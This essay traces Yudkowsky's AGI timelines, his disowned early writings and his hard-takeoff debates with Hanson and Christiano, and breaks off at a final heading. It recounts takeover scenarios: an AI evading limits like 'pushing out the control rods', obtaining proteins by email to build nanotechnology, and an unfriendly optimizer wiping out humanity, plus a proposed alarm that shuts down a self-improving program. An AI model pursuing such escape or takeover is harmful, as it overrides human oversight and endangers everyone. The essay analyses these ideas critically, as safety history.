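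He supported this with cases in which inventors did not know how close they were. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and the brothers flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi gave 90 per cent odds against a chain reaction in uranium about three years before he produced one. Yudkowsky concluded that people can't treat an expert's feeling that AGI is distant as evidence that it is.

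These cases don't show that AGI was near in 2017, and he did not claim that they did. They are also hand-picked, and the history of AI has many opposite cases, in which experts expected success within a decade or two and were wrong. His own forecast of 2008 is one. If experts err this badly in both directions, a forecaster should be unsure, whereas the young Yudkowsky thought 2025 was ridiculously late.

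In January 2017 Yudkowsky made a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan, who paid him $100. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 1 January 2030. People have read the bet as a forecast of a 50 per cent chance of doom by 2030, because at those odds someone who simply held on to the $100 would break even.

That reading leaves out thirteen years of interest. At 2 per cent a year above inflation, $100 grows to about $129 by 2030, and the break-even chance falls to about 35 per cent. At 5.5 per cent it grows to $200, enough for Yudkowsky to repay Caplan in full at no loss. The bet works much like a loan that he need not repay if everyone is dead. He also treated it partly as a joke about Caplan's record of winning bets, so it is poor evidence of how likely he thought a catastrophe was, and losing it in 2030 would not mean he had missed a forecast.

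### "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines"

Yudkowsky gave his fullest explanation on 1 December 2021 in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky 2021), an imaginary dialogue between himself and a series of forecasters who had predicted when AGI would arrive by comparing computers with living things. The first is Moravec, who wrote *Mind Children* (1988). Moravec had studied the retina, the part of the brain whose computations scientists understood best, and from it estimated that a whole brain performs about 10¹³ operations a second. He then extended the trend in computing speed and predicted that supercomputers would reach this level by about 2010.

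Yudkowsky notes that Moravec "just about nailed" the hardware, since supercomputers got there in 2008. AGI did not follow. His explanation is that its arrival depends on three things:

- how much computing power is available, which people can plot on a graph;
- how much researchers know about building minds, which nobody can plot;
- how much computing power it takes to build AGI at each level of knowledge, which nobody knows.

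Yudkowsky argued that the computing power needed for AGI falls as knowledge grows, while the computing power available rises. AGI becomes possible when the two meet. Moravec had carefully plotted the growth in available computing power, but he used a single figure, based on the human brain, for the computing power needed. Yudkowsky thought this figure was nearly irrelevant. The brain also runs on about 20 watts, he wrote, and nobody predicts that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts.

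Yudkowsky's main target was a 2020 report commissioned by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. Its author, Ajeya Cotra, estimated the size of a neural network comparable to a brain, the number of training examples it would need, and the total computation required. After accounting for falling costs and better algorithms, she arrived at a median date of 2050. Yudkowsky recalled "Platt's law", the observation that AI forecasts always give a date about thirty years away, and was unimpressed that hers was exactly thirty.

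He also proposed a test of the claim that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a task every two or three years. At that rate, they would have made AI roughly 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021, so someone with 2006 methods and 50 times the computing power should be able to match the AI of 2021. He thought they plainly could not.

In the comments below the essay, Carl Shulman pointed out that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of people working on AI had grown by only a few. He argued that computing power had therefore contributed more to progress and that forecasters were right to give it the most attention. Paul Christiano, another researcher, cited an experiment with chess programs. A modern program could have won the 1995 world computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power, but modern hardware would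 have cut the winner's computing costs by far more than a thousandfold, so hardware mattered more on that measure. He added that software matters far more if the goal is to reach the 2015 standard of play, because the old programs stop improving however much computing power they get.

This last finding supports Yudkowsky's view that extra hardware is useful only when somebody has an algorithm that can use it. In 2001 he cut the hardware requirement in his forecast a thousandfold or more, but his predicted date still proved wrong because no one had the algorithm.

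Other commenters thought Yudkowsky had been unfair to Moravec. Christiano quoted a passage in which Moravec expected $10 million supercomputers to reach brain-level power before 2010 and $1,000 personal computers to reach it by 2030. He took this to mean transformative AI somewhere between those years, with wide error bars. Daniel Kokotajlo found a forecast in *Mind Children* of human-level power on a personal computer in forty years, or about 2028. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, also expected cheap machines to have the necessary hardware in the 2020s. Yudkowsky replied that Moravec might have revised his claim by 1998, after seeing ten years pass. That is possible, but the passage Christiano quoted predates 1998. On the evidence in the comments, Moravec's AI forecast had not clearly failed when Yudkowsky made it his opening example.

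Yudkowsky reluctantly admits in the dialogue that he had used the method himself. In the section headed 1999, Luke Muehlhauser, who had read a draft, brings up the predictions of "a certain teenaged futurist", meaning Yudkowsky. The character Eliezer would rather not discuss them, because he dislikes people who get something wrong and then argue that nobody else could do better. He then quotes the futurist's estimate of 2020 for AI and his prediction of "nanowar, before 2015". Later he says that the trick "also didn't work when a certain teenager tried it", and recalls wanting to beat Moravec's date by aiming for 2005.

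Yudkowsky excuses his forecast by writing that almost nobody put probability distributions on forecasts in 1999, so it is unfair to blame a nineteen-year-old for giving a single year. Yet in the Plan, which he published on 1 January 2000, he gave 95 and 65 per cent ranges for the arrival of nanotechnology, so he knew how to express uncertainty but didn't do it for AI.

He also says that his younger self was "not completely foolish". He argues that, for all anyone knew in 1999, AGI by 2005 might have been possible, and the right answer was "I don't know". This defense fits the target of 2005 but not the message of January 2001, in which he was sure that 2025 was too late. He never mentions that message or his forecast of 2008.

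The omission is a pity, because the dialogue contains the same argument. When Humbali, an invented critic, calls him overconfident, Eliezer answers that a spreadsheet running on a 100-hertz computer might need a billion processors, and concludes that a machine could match a human mind with less computing power than a brain uses. In 2001 the same comparison, with 200 hertz, had helped him bring the Singularity forward to 2008. Twenty years later he was still confident that less power would be enough, but he no longer thought he could infer a date from this.

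Yudkowsky no longer names years because he considers it "a cognitively harmful sort of activity". He worries that any probabilities he put into words would be "stupider" than his intuitions, and that AGI dates are bad for people's mental health. His one adjustment for experience is to push his private estimates "a little further out" because events have moved more slowly than he expected.

These are sensible reasons for modesty, but they also make him harder to prove wrong, a drawback he partly acknowledges. Elsewhere in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he credits his younger self with being "plainly and simply wrong in a way that he noticed", and mocks forecasters who avoid this by giving wide ranges. Someone who gives no range at all is even harder to catch out. Under pressure from Humbali, he concedes that his behaviour implies a median "well before 2050", but nobody will be able to say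 that he was wrong about that until 2050, if then.

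## Why Yudkowsky called his early writings obsolete

Yudkowsky also disowned the texts in which he had named those years. He posted notices on his website disowning everything he had written before a certain date, but did not explain in them what had gone wrong. He gave his explanation in a series of autobiographical blog posts in September 2008, where he described a mistake about morality and hardly mentioned his forecasts.

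### Four cut-offs

On his homepage, Yudkowsky asks readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person" who happens to share his name, and adds, "I do not share his opinions." His page about the Singularity sets the cutoff a year later. An older homepage, which a reader of his blog quoted back to him, gives a third cutoff, and the compiler of the LessWrong list of his publications gives a fourth.

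| Notice | What it covers | Wording | Probable date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older homepage | 2001 or earlier, with 2002–2003 "an iffy call" | "horrifically obsolete" | Before September 2008 |
| Current homepage | 2001 or earlier | "a different person" | Last edited in 2013 or later |
| Singularity page | 2002 or earlier | "completely obsolete" | Uncertain, perhaps about 2006 |
| LessWrong list | Writing on AI before 2006 | "now obsolete" | About 2011 |

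The dates are inferred from clues in the text. The reader who quoted the older homepage asked which ideas had failed and what had replaced them. Somebody later replied with "information from the future", linking to a post of 19 September 2008, so the question must be older than that. The current homepage and the Singularity page both name MIRI, which took that name in 2013. But on the Singularity page Yudkowsky also writes that a book containing one of his chapters is "now supposed to come out in late 2006", and it came out in 2007. Whoever updated the institute's name did not change that line, so the notice itself may be years older than the last edit.

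Yudkowsky's last dated forecast, a range of 2005 to 2020, was in a message he sent on 22 January 2002. It is obsolete by the 2002 cutoff on the Singularity page, but he sent it three weeks after the 2001 cutoff on his homepage. He probably didn't have that message in mind when he picked either year.

Yudkowsky wrote the chapter in the delayed book, "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", in 2002. In a separate note on the same page, he writes that he no longer considers its theory useful for building an AI from scratch, but that it "still stands as a decent hypothesis" about how human intelligence evolved. That contradicts "completely obsolete" if the phrase is taken literally, so it makes more sense as a warning against using the old work to build anything.

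Yudkowsky does not call his 2004 essay "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" obsolete. He lists it under "Older Essays" and describes it as taking "a stab at" what people might want a Friendly AI to do if they knew how to build one. The essay is later than all of his own cut-off dates. Only the LessWrong compiler's rule would make it obsolete, and the compiler's reason was that AI is a fast-moving field. Yudkowsky instead objected to his early work because he thought it had been wrong when he wrote it.

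### The argument for building superintelligence quickly

The 2008 posts appeared on Overcoming Bias, a blog where Hanson also wrote. In them, Yudkowsky refers to his former selves by year, as Eliezer1997 or Eliezer2001, much as he refers to a "different person" on his homepage. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he admits that people who were there had corrected his memory once. He was unsure of the order of events, "let alone what year", and could not stand to read his old writing. Because the posts are a reconstruction, dated documents are better evidence where they disagree.

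Yudkowsky (2008), in *Raised in Technophilia*, recalls reading Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out* at the age of nine. Pournelle wrote it in reply to people who had forecast famine and exhausted resources in the 1960s and 1970s. Yudkowsky grew up seeing scientists and engineers as opposed by the sort of people who had once resisted smallpox vaccination and steam engines. He distrusted anyone who remarked that technology has risks as well as benefits, because he suspected them of wanting to regulate it out of existence. Nanotechnology was the first exception he noticed, followed later by engineered plagues, but he did not think of AI as dangerous at all.

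Yudkowsky explains in *My Best and Worst Mistake* that he had also refused to define intelligence. He thought researchers defined it as something easy, such as logical reasoning, built a simple program that did it, and then announced that they had built intelligence. This was a fair complaint about AI research, but refusing to define intelligence also let him avoid saying exactly what a superintelligence would do.

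By 1997 he believed that any superintelligence would do what was right, and would understand what was right better than people could. He then tried to prove that building one was the right thing to do, whatever the truth about morality. Yudkowsky, in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, reconstructs the argument, which in symbols comes to this, with *p* as the chance that life has meaning:

gain from building = *p* × (gain if life has meaning) + (1 − *p*) × (gain if it has none)

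Yudkowsky reasoned that if life has no meaning, every outcome is worth the same, so that possibility can be ignored when deciding what to do. If life does have meaning, he argued, humans had failed to find it in 2,500 years of philosophy and needed something smarter to do so. His reply to the objection that a superintelligence might kill everybody was that either killing everybody was right, or nothing was right and so building the machine wasn't wrong.

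He also had a theory about why philosophers were stuck on morality. He thought the problem was probably linked to consciousness, that explaining consciousness would require new physics, and that human minds could not grasp the answer. Handing the problem over to a superintelligence therefore seemed to him the only way to make progress.

If superintelligence could only help, the fear of nanotechnological weapons that motivated the 2010 target was a reason to build it as soon as possible.

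Yudkowsky later thought he had been wrong to assume that a logic able to compel any mind must be what people mean by "right". He had never stated this assumption, so he had never examined it. He had been good at finding flaws in other people's arguments but had not applied that skill to his own.

### How he gave it up

Yudkowsky had assumed that if life was meaningless, the value of building the AI was zero. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he writes that he first doubted this in 2000, when it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 90 per cent chance that life has meaning, and that building the AI is then worth 100. If the meaningless case counts as zero, the expected gain from building it is 90. But if people would still rather live in the meaningless case, and the loss is 1,000 if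 the AI kills them, the expected gain is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10, and building it is a mistake.

He could have ignored this by his own premises, since in a meaningless world there is nothing right about respecting anyone's wishes. He kept working on the problem partly because he disliked leaving a gap in a neat theory. He also saw that people with such a preference would have a reason to oppose his project and back a rival. And he thought of Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute and would presumably prefer not to die. So he began to work out how a programmer might write a fallback morality into an AI in case it did not find one by itself, and this work became Friendly AI.

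Documents from the time support this part of the story, beginning with his April 2001 revision of *The Singularitarian Principles*. Two months later, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) still hoped that a machine would be better at moral philosophy than its makers. He described a "truly perfect" Friendly AI as one that would do the right thing even if every programmer was mistaken about what that was, but it would also have to match ordinary intuitions, such as not killing people off. This position is about halfway between the 1997 belief and its abandonment.

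Over the next two years, Yudkowsky changed his mind slowly. Because he treated Friendly AI as a contingency plan, he could admit a 10 per cent chance that he had been wrong, and then 20 per cent, without changing what he was doing. He regrets this in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, because his discovery that AI could be dangerous should have made him stop and rethink the whole plan. He gave up his idea of an open-source Manhattan Project but still wanted to start coding as soon as the institute had the money.

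Yudkowsky's two explanations for abandoning the open-source project differ slightly. In the 2008 post, he presents it as the one change that followed from taking the danger seriously. In the September 2000 notice, the only reason he gave was that a better design might need fewer people. He may have had both reasons.

Yudkowsky finally gave up the old belief because of a science fiction story he was trying to write, in which a physical effect forced the future towards a particular outcome without any thinking. He already had two examples of things that produce improbable results, human intelligence and natural selection, and had treated them as opposites. With a third, he saw that all of them were "optimization processes", meaning things that squeeze the future into a narrow part of what is possible.

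Once he thought of intelligence this way, nothing about it guaranteed good behaviour. A machine could model the world accurately, predict the results of its actions and choose the actions whose results ranked highest on some scale, and its builders could give it any scale. A superintelligence that ranked outcomes by the number of paperclips could steer the future just as well as one that cared about people. This undermined the remaining term of his 1997 argument, because even if life had a meaning, the machine need not look for it or act on it.

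He then concluded that his own 1997 design, as far as it was coherent enough to do anything, would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, "computers without programs to run, stored energy without a use".

In the comments, a reader called Roko objected that not every mind is an optimization process, and accused Yudkowsky of applying his new idea to everything. Yudkowsky agreed that humans don't fit the pattern, but held on to the insight. The objection matters for how people ought to build an AI, but Yudkowsky's old claim that *every* superintelligence would be good still fails, because a single possible counterexample refutes it.

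*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* places the collapse in late 2002. *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, a short description of the series by Yudkowsky and Ruby, puts the final step in 2003. One commenter thought most of the change came a year earlier than Yudkowsky remembered. This uncertainty is probably why his cut-off dates for obsolete writings vary between 2001 and 2003.

Yudkowsky concluded that he had to stop. For six years he had argued that going ahead at full speed was the wisest choice available, but he now thought that even the wisest choice could kill everyone. He needed to say "I'm not ready" and "I don't know how to do this yet," which he found hard because people who worked on general AI gave credit for code, or at least for a plan to write some. Goertzel, commenting on the post, thought he was exaggerating the difficulty, since universities were full of people doing theoretical AI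 research.

The institute's later actions only partly fit the sudden halt Yudkowsky remembered. It cancelled Flare in 2003, as one would expect of a group that had decided not to start coding, but in April of that year he was still looking for programmers. He may have wanted them to work on theory, or he may have stopped less suddenly than he remembered.

### What he did not take back

Yudkowsky does not retract a date in any of the posts that describe the change in his views from 1997 to 2002. This is odd, given when they appeared. By September 2008, the 2005 target had passed and only three months remained of 2008, once his most probable year, but he mentions neither date.

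He refers once to the time remaining, when he recalls his reasons for being honest with Atkins in 2000. He says he worried that someone might invent a reliable lie detector before the Singularity, "sometime over the next thirty years". That allows for dates as late as 2030, but in January 2001 he had called 2025 ridiculously far beyond the expected date. He may have meant thirty years as an outer limit, or he may have attributed some of his later caution to his younger self. Either way, the phrase is not reliable evidence of his forecast in 2000.

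On the Singularity page he comes slightly closer to a revision, writing that the kind of Singularity he works on "has little to do with Moore's Law". Moore's Law is the trend of steady growth in computing power, and he had started from it in "Staring into the Singularity". But this remark is about what the word "Singularity" means, and he does not mention the years he once derived from the trend. He also still felt pressure from the trend at the time of the break. A commenter quoted a message of 9 December 2002 in which he wrote that "Moore's Law goes on ticking" while nobody paid for research into enhancing human intelligence.

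*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* contains the retraction closest to a claim about takeoff. Yudkowsky writes that he used to think the intelligence explosion was "invulnerable", meaning that it would happen if humanity survived long enough, and that the resulting AI would be too smart for anything to corrupt it. Giving this up means accepting that the explosion might go wrong, and perhaps that it might never come, but not that it would be slow. The Singularity page still describes a feedback cycle that "would shoot upward", and he still expects technology to surpass human intelligence "very shortly – on a historical scale".

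Whether a superintelligence would be kind has no bearing on how quickly it could improve itself. Someone can therefore change her mind completely about the first question and keep her old opinion about the second without contradiction.

The arrival date is different, because his early dates depended on what he planned to do. When he decided that he was not ready to write the program, he removed the main reason for expecting superhuman AI before 2010. He should then have moved his estimate back towards 2020, his old date for a project run by others, or later if those people were slower than he thought. This may be why he gave no new range after January 2002, but that is a guess, because he never made the connection in his 2008 posts.

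In the comments on Yudkowsky's *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), the AI researcher Shane Legg called it risky to solve Friendliness before building a powerful AI. He expected that solving Friendliness would take longer than somebody else would need to build a powerful AI, so Yudkowsky was unlikely to be first. Yudkowsky replied that nobody could see what the problem required "until you can turn your back on your rivals and the ticking clock". Legg answered that his point still stood, because one small group working on a harder version of the problem with fewer methods would probably not get there first and so would probably not affect the future. In his reply to Legg, Yudkowsky did not claim that the time pressure had eased. He had treated the shortage of time as a reason to hurry in 1999, but by 2008 he thought he had to ignore it in order to think.

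### Whether a blanket notice helps the reader

Yudkowsky disowned his early writings all at once because he blamed his slow retreat between 2000 and 2002 on admitting his errors one at a time. Each small admission let him patch the argument and keep the plan. "It's far more efficient to admit one huge mistake" than many little ones, he wrote. He thought that a person who finds that a foundation is wrong should stop relying on everything built on it and start again.

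On this view, the notices are honest and protect readers. Yudkowsky wrote the early texts assuming that AI could do no harm, and that assumption could affect almost any passage, including those on funding and software licences. Checking every sentence would take a long time and might miss some of its effects, so a reader who wants to build an AI is safer ignoring all of the early texts.

But Yudkowsky recommended that people stop relying on a belief and also rethink it to see whether it still holds, and a blanket notice does not report the result of that rethinking. A reader who had only the notices and the text of "Staring into the Singularity" would conclude that he had given up both the idea that a self-improving program could shoot past human intelligence and the idea that superintelligence is automatically good. He had given up only the second, but the notices do not distinguish between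 them.

The vagueness also makes criticism harder. If someone quotes a failed forecast from 1999, Yudkowsky can truthfully answer that he disowned it long ago, without saying whether it failed because of bad luck, a bad method or the mistake about morality. He might still be using the same method. On the homepage he goes further and attributes the old opinions to another person, which would excuse him from explaining them at all. He was obviously joking, though one LessWrong reader took it literally and told the others that a namesake had written one of the teenage stories.

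Few people have published such a detailed account of their own foolishness as Yudkowsky. On morality, he answers the reader who asked which ideas had failed by setting out the old argument, its hidden assumption, and what replaced it. He offers no comparable account of his forecasts in these posts. A commenter called Cormac asked how much his past failures had reduced his confidence in his current thinking, and he does not answer in the post itself. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, presents the series as an illustration of "the dynamics of irrational belief", a purpose for which one well-understood error was enough.

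The charitable reading therefore fits Yudkowsky's moral philosophy and his plans, while the critical one fits his dates and his view of takeoff. He could have answered most of the criticism with a short list saying that he no longer believed superintelligence would be good by default, no longer trusted any of his dates, and still expected a fast takeoff. His September 2000 notice on the Plan, though optimistic, came closer to this because he explained in it what had changed and why.

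Notices on a personal website also reach only the people who visit it. *Creating Friendly AI* dates from June 2001, so all the cut-offs cover it. After 2013 MIRI reissued it under the institute's new name. The title page has a line explaining that MIRI was previously the Singularity Institute, but the title page, abstract and preface contain no warning that the author had disowned the work. The preface still recommends reading it "straight through" to anyone who needs "well-grounded knowledge of the subject".

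## Hard takeoff, the belief that was kept

In his notices, Yudkowsky disowns everything he wrote in 2001, but he kept one claim from that year, that the first AI able to improve itself would go through a hard takeoff. He restated it in 2007, 2008 and 2013, and argued about it at length in 2021. By 2025, when he co-wrote a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, his argument for those dangers no longer depended on it. He largely kept the conclusion over those years, though his reasons for it changed a good deal.

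### The toll bridge

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky called a hard takeoff a "conservative" assumption, and explained this by comparison with a toll bridge. A careful investor assumes that half the expected number of drivers will pay, while a careful engineer assumes that ten times the expected number will cross, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. Similarly, a cautious futurist assumes that an AI will need months or years to pass human ability, while a cautious designer of Friendly AI assumes "weeks or hours", because a design that can cope with a hard takeoff can probably cope with a soft one too.

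Just as an engineer can plan for more trucks than he expects, a designer could prepare for a hard takeoff while thinking it unlikely. An AI that ran a city's traffic would affect a few million drivers, while one with advanced nanotechnology would affect billions of people. By Yudkowsky's rough calculation, a 0.1 per cent chance of the AI with nanotechnology therefore deserves as much attention as a certainty of the one running traffic.

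A few pages later, he wrote that he pictured an "ultrarapid takeoff" partly because "I think it's actually the most likely scenario". The 2001 text therefore contained a forecast as well as a safety margin. He gave no probability, though, and the most likely of several scenarios can still have less than an even chance.

He took the possibility of a hard takeoff seriously even for primitive programs. He thought Lenat had run a tiny but real risk of one by switching on Eurisko for the first time, and it disturbed him that nobody had worried. The physicists of the Manhattan Project had at least calculated whether an atomic bomb could set fire to the atmosphere. He suggested an alarm for any program that improved itself. A program that normally made 1,000 improvements a day should page the programmers and shut down if it made 50,000 within 24 hours. It should check the count after every improvement,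 since "a lot can happen in an hour". He expected almost every alert to be false, because a sudden burst of improvements might "peter out almost immediately".

In the same part of the treatise, Yudkowsky wrote that the takeoff threshold depended only on how much computing power the AI had and how well it could rewrite its own code. The longer people took to build AI, the more computing power they would have, so the takeoff could start from a lower level of intelligence and would run faster.

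In the arithmetic of "Staring into the Singularity", a later arrival date didn't change the length of the takeoff, but under the 2001 argument it makes the takeoff shorter. Each missed date was therefore a reason to believe more strongly in a hard takeoff, though Yudkowsky doesn't appear to have drawn this conclusion.

### Three schools

In September 2007, Yudkowsky's essay *Three Major Singularity Schools*, published on the institute's blog (MIRI 2007), sorted believers in the Singularity into three camps, each with a modest "core claim" and a bolder "strong claim".

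- Accelerating Change, the school of Kurzweil: technology speeds itself up. The strong claim is that it follows smooth curves, so people can predict "with fair precision" when AI will arrive.
- Event Horizon, the school of Vinge: smarter-than-human minds will make the future stranger than most science fiction. The strong claim is that nobody can predict anything beyond that point.
- Intelligence Explosion, the school of Good and Yudkowsky: smarter minds can design still smarter minds. The strong claim is that this cycle goes "FOOM", like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement triggering on average more than 1.000 others of similar size.

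He pointed out that the core claims support each other while the strong claims conflict. Someone who extends Moore's Law to 2099, for instance, assumes that progress keeps its old pace after machines smarter than people take over the research.

The essay separates the existence of the feedback cycle from its strength, which he had treated as one claim in 2001. A reader could now accept that better AI helps people build better AI and still doubt that the process would run away. He also dropped the phrase "weeks or hours" and wrote only that progress would move to the timescale of transistors instead of neurons. He attributed the prediction of precise dates to a rival school's strong claim, although ten years earlier he had drawn a line through two old forecasts and arrived at 2008. He called himself an advocate of the intelligence explosion but again gave no probability.

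### How improvement fizzles out or runs away

The strong claim depends on that figure of 1.000. Suppose that researchers improve an AI by 10 units on some scale, and that the better AI then finds further improvements. Let *k* stand for the number of further units that each unit of improvement leads to. If *k* is 0.5, the first 10 units lead to 5 more, those lead to 2.5, and so on. The total improvement, counting the researchers' 10 units as the first round, comes to this:

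| *k* | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 65 | 88 | 99 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
| 1.1 | 159 | 573 | 11,639 |

The AI's self-improvement eventually stalls below 1 and keeps accelerating above 1. After three rounds, though, the totals for 0.9 and 1.1 are only 27 and 33, so it would be easy to mistake one for the other early on.

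The table also doesn't show how long a round takes. The runaway case reaches 11,639 in half a century if each round takes a year, but in about two days if each takes an hour. A hard takeoff therefore requires a high enough *k* and very short rounds.

### Hanson's objection

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about hard takeoff on the Overcoming Bias blog in late 2008. Their posts appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that planned to privately use its tools to improve its tools until it could burst out and "take over the world". He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

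Hanson thought Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and an early form of the web. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its tools hadn't made its members radically more productive, even at improving tools. As in 1998, Hanson concluded that progress depends on many small insights, which for tools come from a large community of people who build and use them. He saw no reason to expect a single AI, or a small team of AIs, to be an exception.

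Yudkowsky's answer was "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes part of what it uses to produce the next output. Engelbart's team had better tools but the same brains, whereas an AI that rewrites itself changes the system that does the thinking. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood recursivity and didn't see that AIs would gain more from their early successes than human teams with tools do.

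The Engelbart case is good evidence that a feedback loop is not enough by itself, and that even a gifted team can have a *k* far below 1. Yudkowsky identified a real difference between Engelbart's team and a self-improving AI. That difference is a reason to expect a higher *k* for the AI, but it doesn't show that *k* is above 1, and neither man had a way to measure *k*.

In later posts Yudkowsky restored the timescale, saying that by "fast" he meant weeks or hours, not years or decades. Garfinkel later criticised his confidence in this claim. Yudkowsky also argued that a soft takeoff would be something of a coincidence, because a system that feeds its improvements back into itself should either stall or explode. It would rise at a steady, moderate pace only if its returns diminished at exactly the right rate. In the table, this requires *k* to stay very close to 1.

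But something has kept the world economy close to 1 for decades. People have reinvested the results of their inventions in further inventions, and growth has been roughly exponential, without stalling or exploding. Yudkowsky's explanation was that humans had never been able to reinvest in their own brains. If he is right, we can't learn much about self-improving AI from the history of economic growth. But if growth depends on many different inputs, some of which are always scarce, an AI economy might stay close to 1 for the same reason the human one does.

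### Intelligence explosion microeconomics

By 2013 Yudkowsky was treating the size of the returns as an open research problem, which he called "returns on cognitive reinvestment" in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013). An AI invests mental work in better algorithms or more computers, gains more capacity for mental work, and invests that in turn. He set out three possibilities.

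Many computing problems need exponentially more work for each further step in performance. An AI that invests a million units of work might get back only the base-10 logarithm of that, which is 6. If it adds those 6 units to its investment, the next return is 6.000003. Self-improvement then fizzles almost as soon as it starts, and even a machine as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann might not be worth building.

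In the **combustion** scenario, returns stay slightly above the break-even point, as they have in the world economy. No single AI matters much beside billions of people, but AIs gradually do more of the work, and growth speeds up. Yudkowsky roughly attributed this view to Hanson, who had predicted that the economy would double somewhere between once a month and once a year. Both men therefore expected enormous changes, but they disagreed about whether one AI would get far ahead of everyone else.

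Yudkowsky argued that better minds need not be exponentially harder to make, because evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He thought an AI that got good returns from improving itself could rewrite its software or buy or steal more computers. It could then email DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, some within 72 hours, and use the proteins to build its own nanotechnology.

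He illustrated the difference between slow and fast growth with the first nuclear reactor, which Fermi started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, a figure called *k*, and the reactor's output doubled every two minutes. That was slow enough to control because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons arrived late, from the decay of fission products. If the prompt neutrons, which fission releases immediately, had reached the same *k* on their own, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

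The comparison shows why the length of each round matters. An AI that has to wait for people to build new chip factories gets most of its improvements late, while one that can rewrite its own software on computers it already has gets them promptly. Yudkowsky said he was not arguing from analogy, and he pointed out one difference between an AI and a reactor. Uranium does not try to push the control rods out, but an AI with a goal would look for ways around whatever was slowing it down.

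This was his most cautious version. He accepted that further work might show that self-improving AIs won't improve at explosive rates, and he said people probably can't know when an intelligence explosion would happen. He still devoted the longest part of the paper to defending a hard takeoff.

### Christiano's objection

MIRI (2021) published Yudkowsky's debate with Christiano on 22 November 2021. The debate began on 14 September, when Yudkowsky commented live on Christiano's 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds". Christiano thought an intelligence explosion very likely, but he expected a slow takeoff, meaning that the world economy would double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Even this would be a huge upheaval, since the economy would have to grow by about 19 per cent a year.

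Christiano's main objection was that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at AI research, somebody will build one that is a little worse. Companies will make a great deal of money from the worse one and compete to improve it, so the world will already be changing quickly when the better one arrives. A hard takeoff would require nearly everyone to overlook this enormous opportunity until shortly before then.

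Yudkowsky replied that people overlook such opportunities all the time. He thought an approach could well be nearly useless until somebody adds a missing piece, and that regulation and slow adoption could well keep weaker AIs from doing much for the economy. He also pointed to human evolution, which changed the brain gradually but produced a species far more capable than its nearest relatives. He objected, too, to Christiano's remark that a slower takeoff means faster progress. Christiano meant that large effects would come sooner relative to superintelligence. Yudkowsky thought this "disingenuous", since people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect a longer wait for those effects, counting from 2021.

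Yudkowsky and Christiano both looked for evidence in current research. On 19 October Yudkowsky noted "an iota of evidence" for Christiano's side. Two weeks later he came across EfficientZero, a program that had reportedly learned to play Atari games from only 100,000 frames. He thought that, if the report was true, it falsified Christiano's view of modern AI. The two also disagreed about how big a jump had come with AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players.

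Christiano and Yudkowsky found one question on which their forecasts differed. Christiano put the chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at under 8 per cent, and Yudkowsky put it at 16 per cent or more. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores. Someone who had thought the two men equally likely to be right, and who took 8 and 16 per cent as their exact forecasts, should then have made a modest shift, raising the chance that Yudkowsky had the better view from one half to two thirds. AI progress was also faster than Christiano expected, but this can happen in a slow takeoff too.

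### What Yudkowsky conceded

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that if anyone builds a superhuman AI with anything like present methods, it will kill everybody. They are very confident of this, but they decline to predict when it will happen. Although they still describe AIs improving AIs, their conclusion would follow even if AIs took years to become superhuman. In the story they tell to illustrate the danger, the AI works for many months before humanity loses.

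He had also changed his mind about how a hard takeoff would start. In 2001 he expected it to come from "the dynamics of recursive self-enhancement", with the machine rewriting itself. By the 2020s he thought human researchers might make a large enough leap before any AI could rewrite itself. In 2017 he had admitted to losing money by betting against AlphaGo, which improved faster than he expected without redesigning itself. He concluded that his view had not been extreme enough.

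That concedes a point about the mechanism. He may still have good reason to keep the conclusion, since AlphaGo was new evidence that a program can quickly surpass human ability in one field. But the change makes his claim harder to test. If AIs prove poor at improving themselves, which would have counted against him in 2001, he can now say that humans may do it for them.

He had less to concede on computing power, since he had always held that a crude design needs more of it. The enormous data centres of 2025 fit that view, but not his 2001 expectation that a cluster of ordinary computers would be enough. The fictional AI in the 2025 book belongs to a large company and runs on about 200,000 specialised chips.

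Yudkowsky and Soares proposed international monitoring of anyone with more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024. A limit that low makes sense only if a small project might build superhuman AI, perhaps after somebody finds a more efficient method. The idea that a small team could do this started as a plan and seems to have survived as a danger to guard against.

### A verdict on the schools

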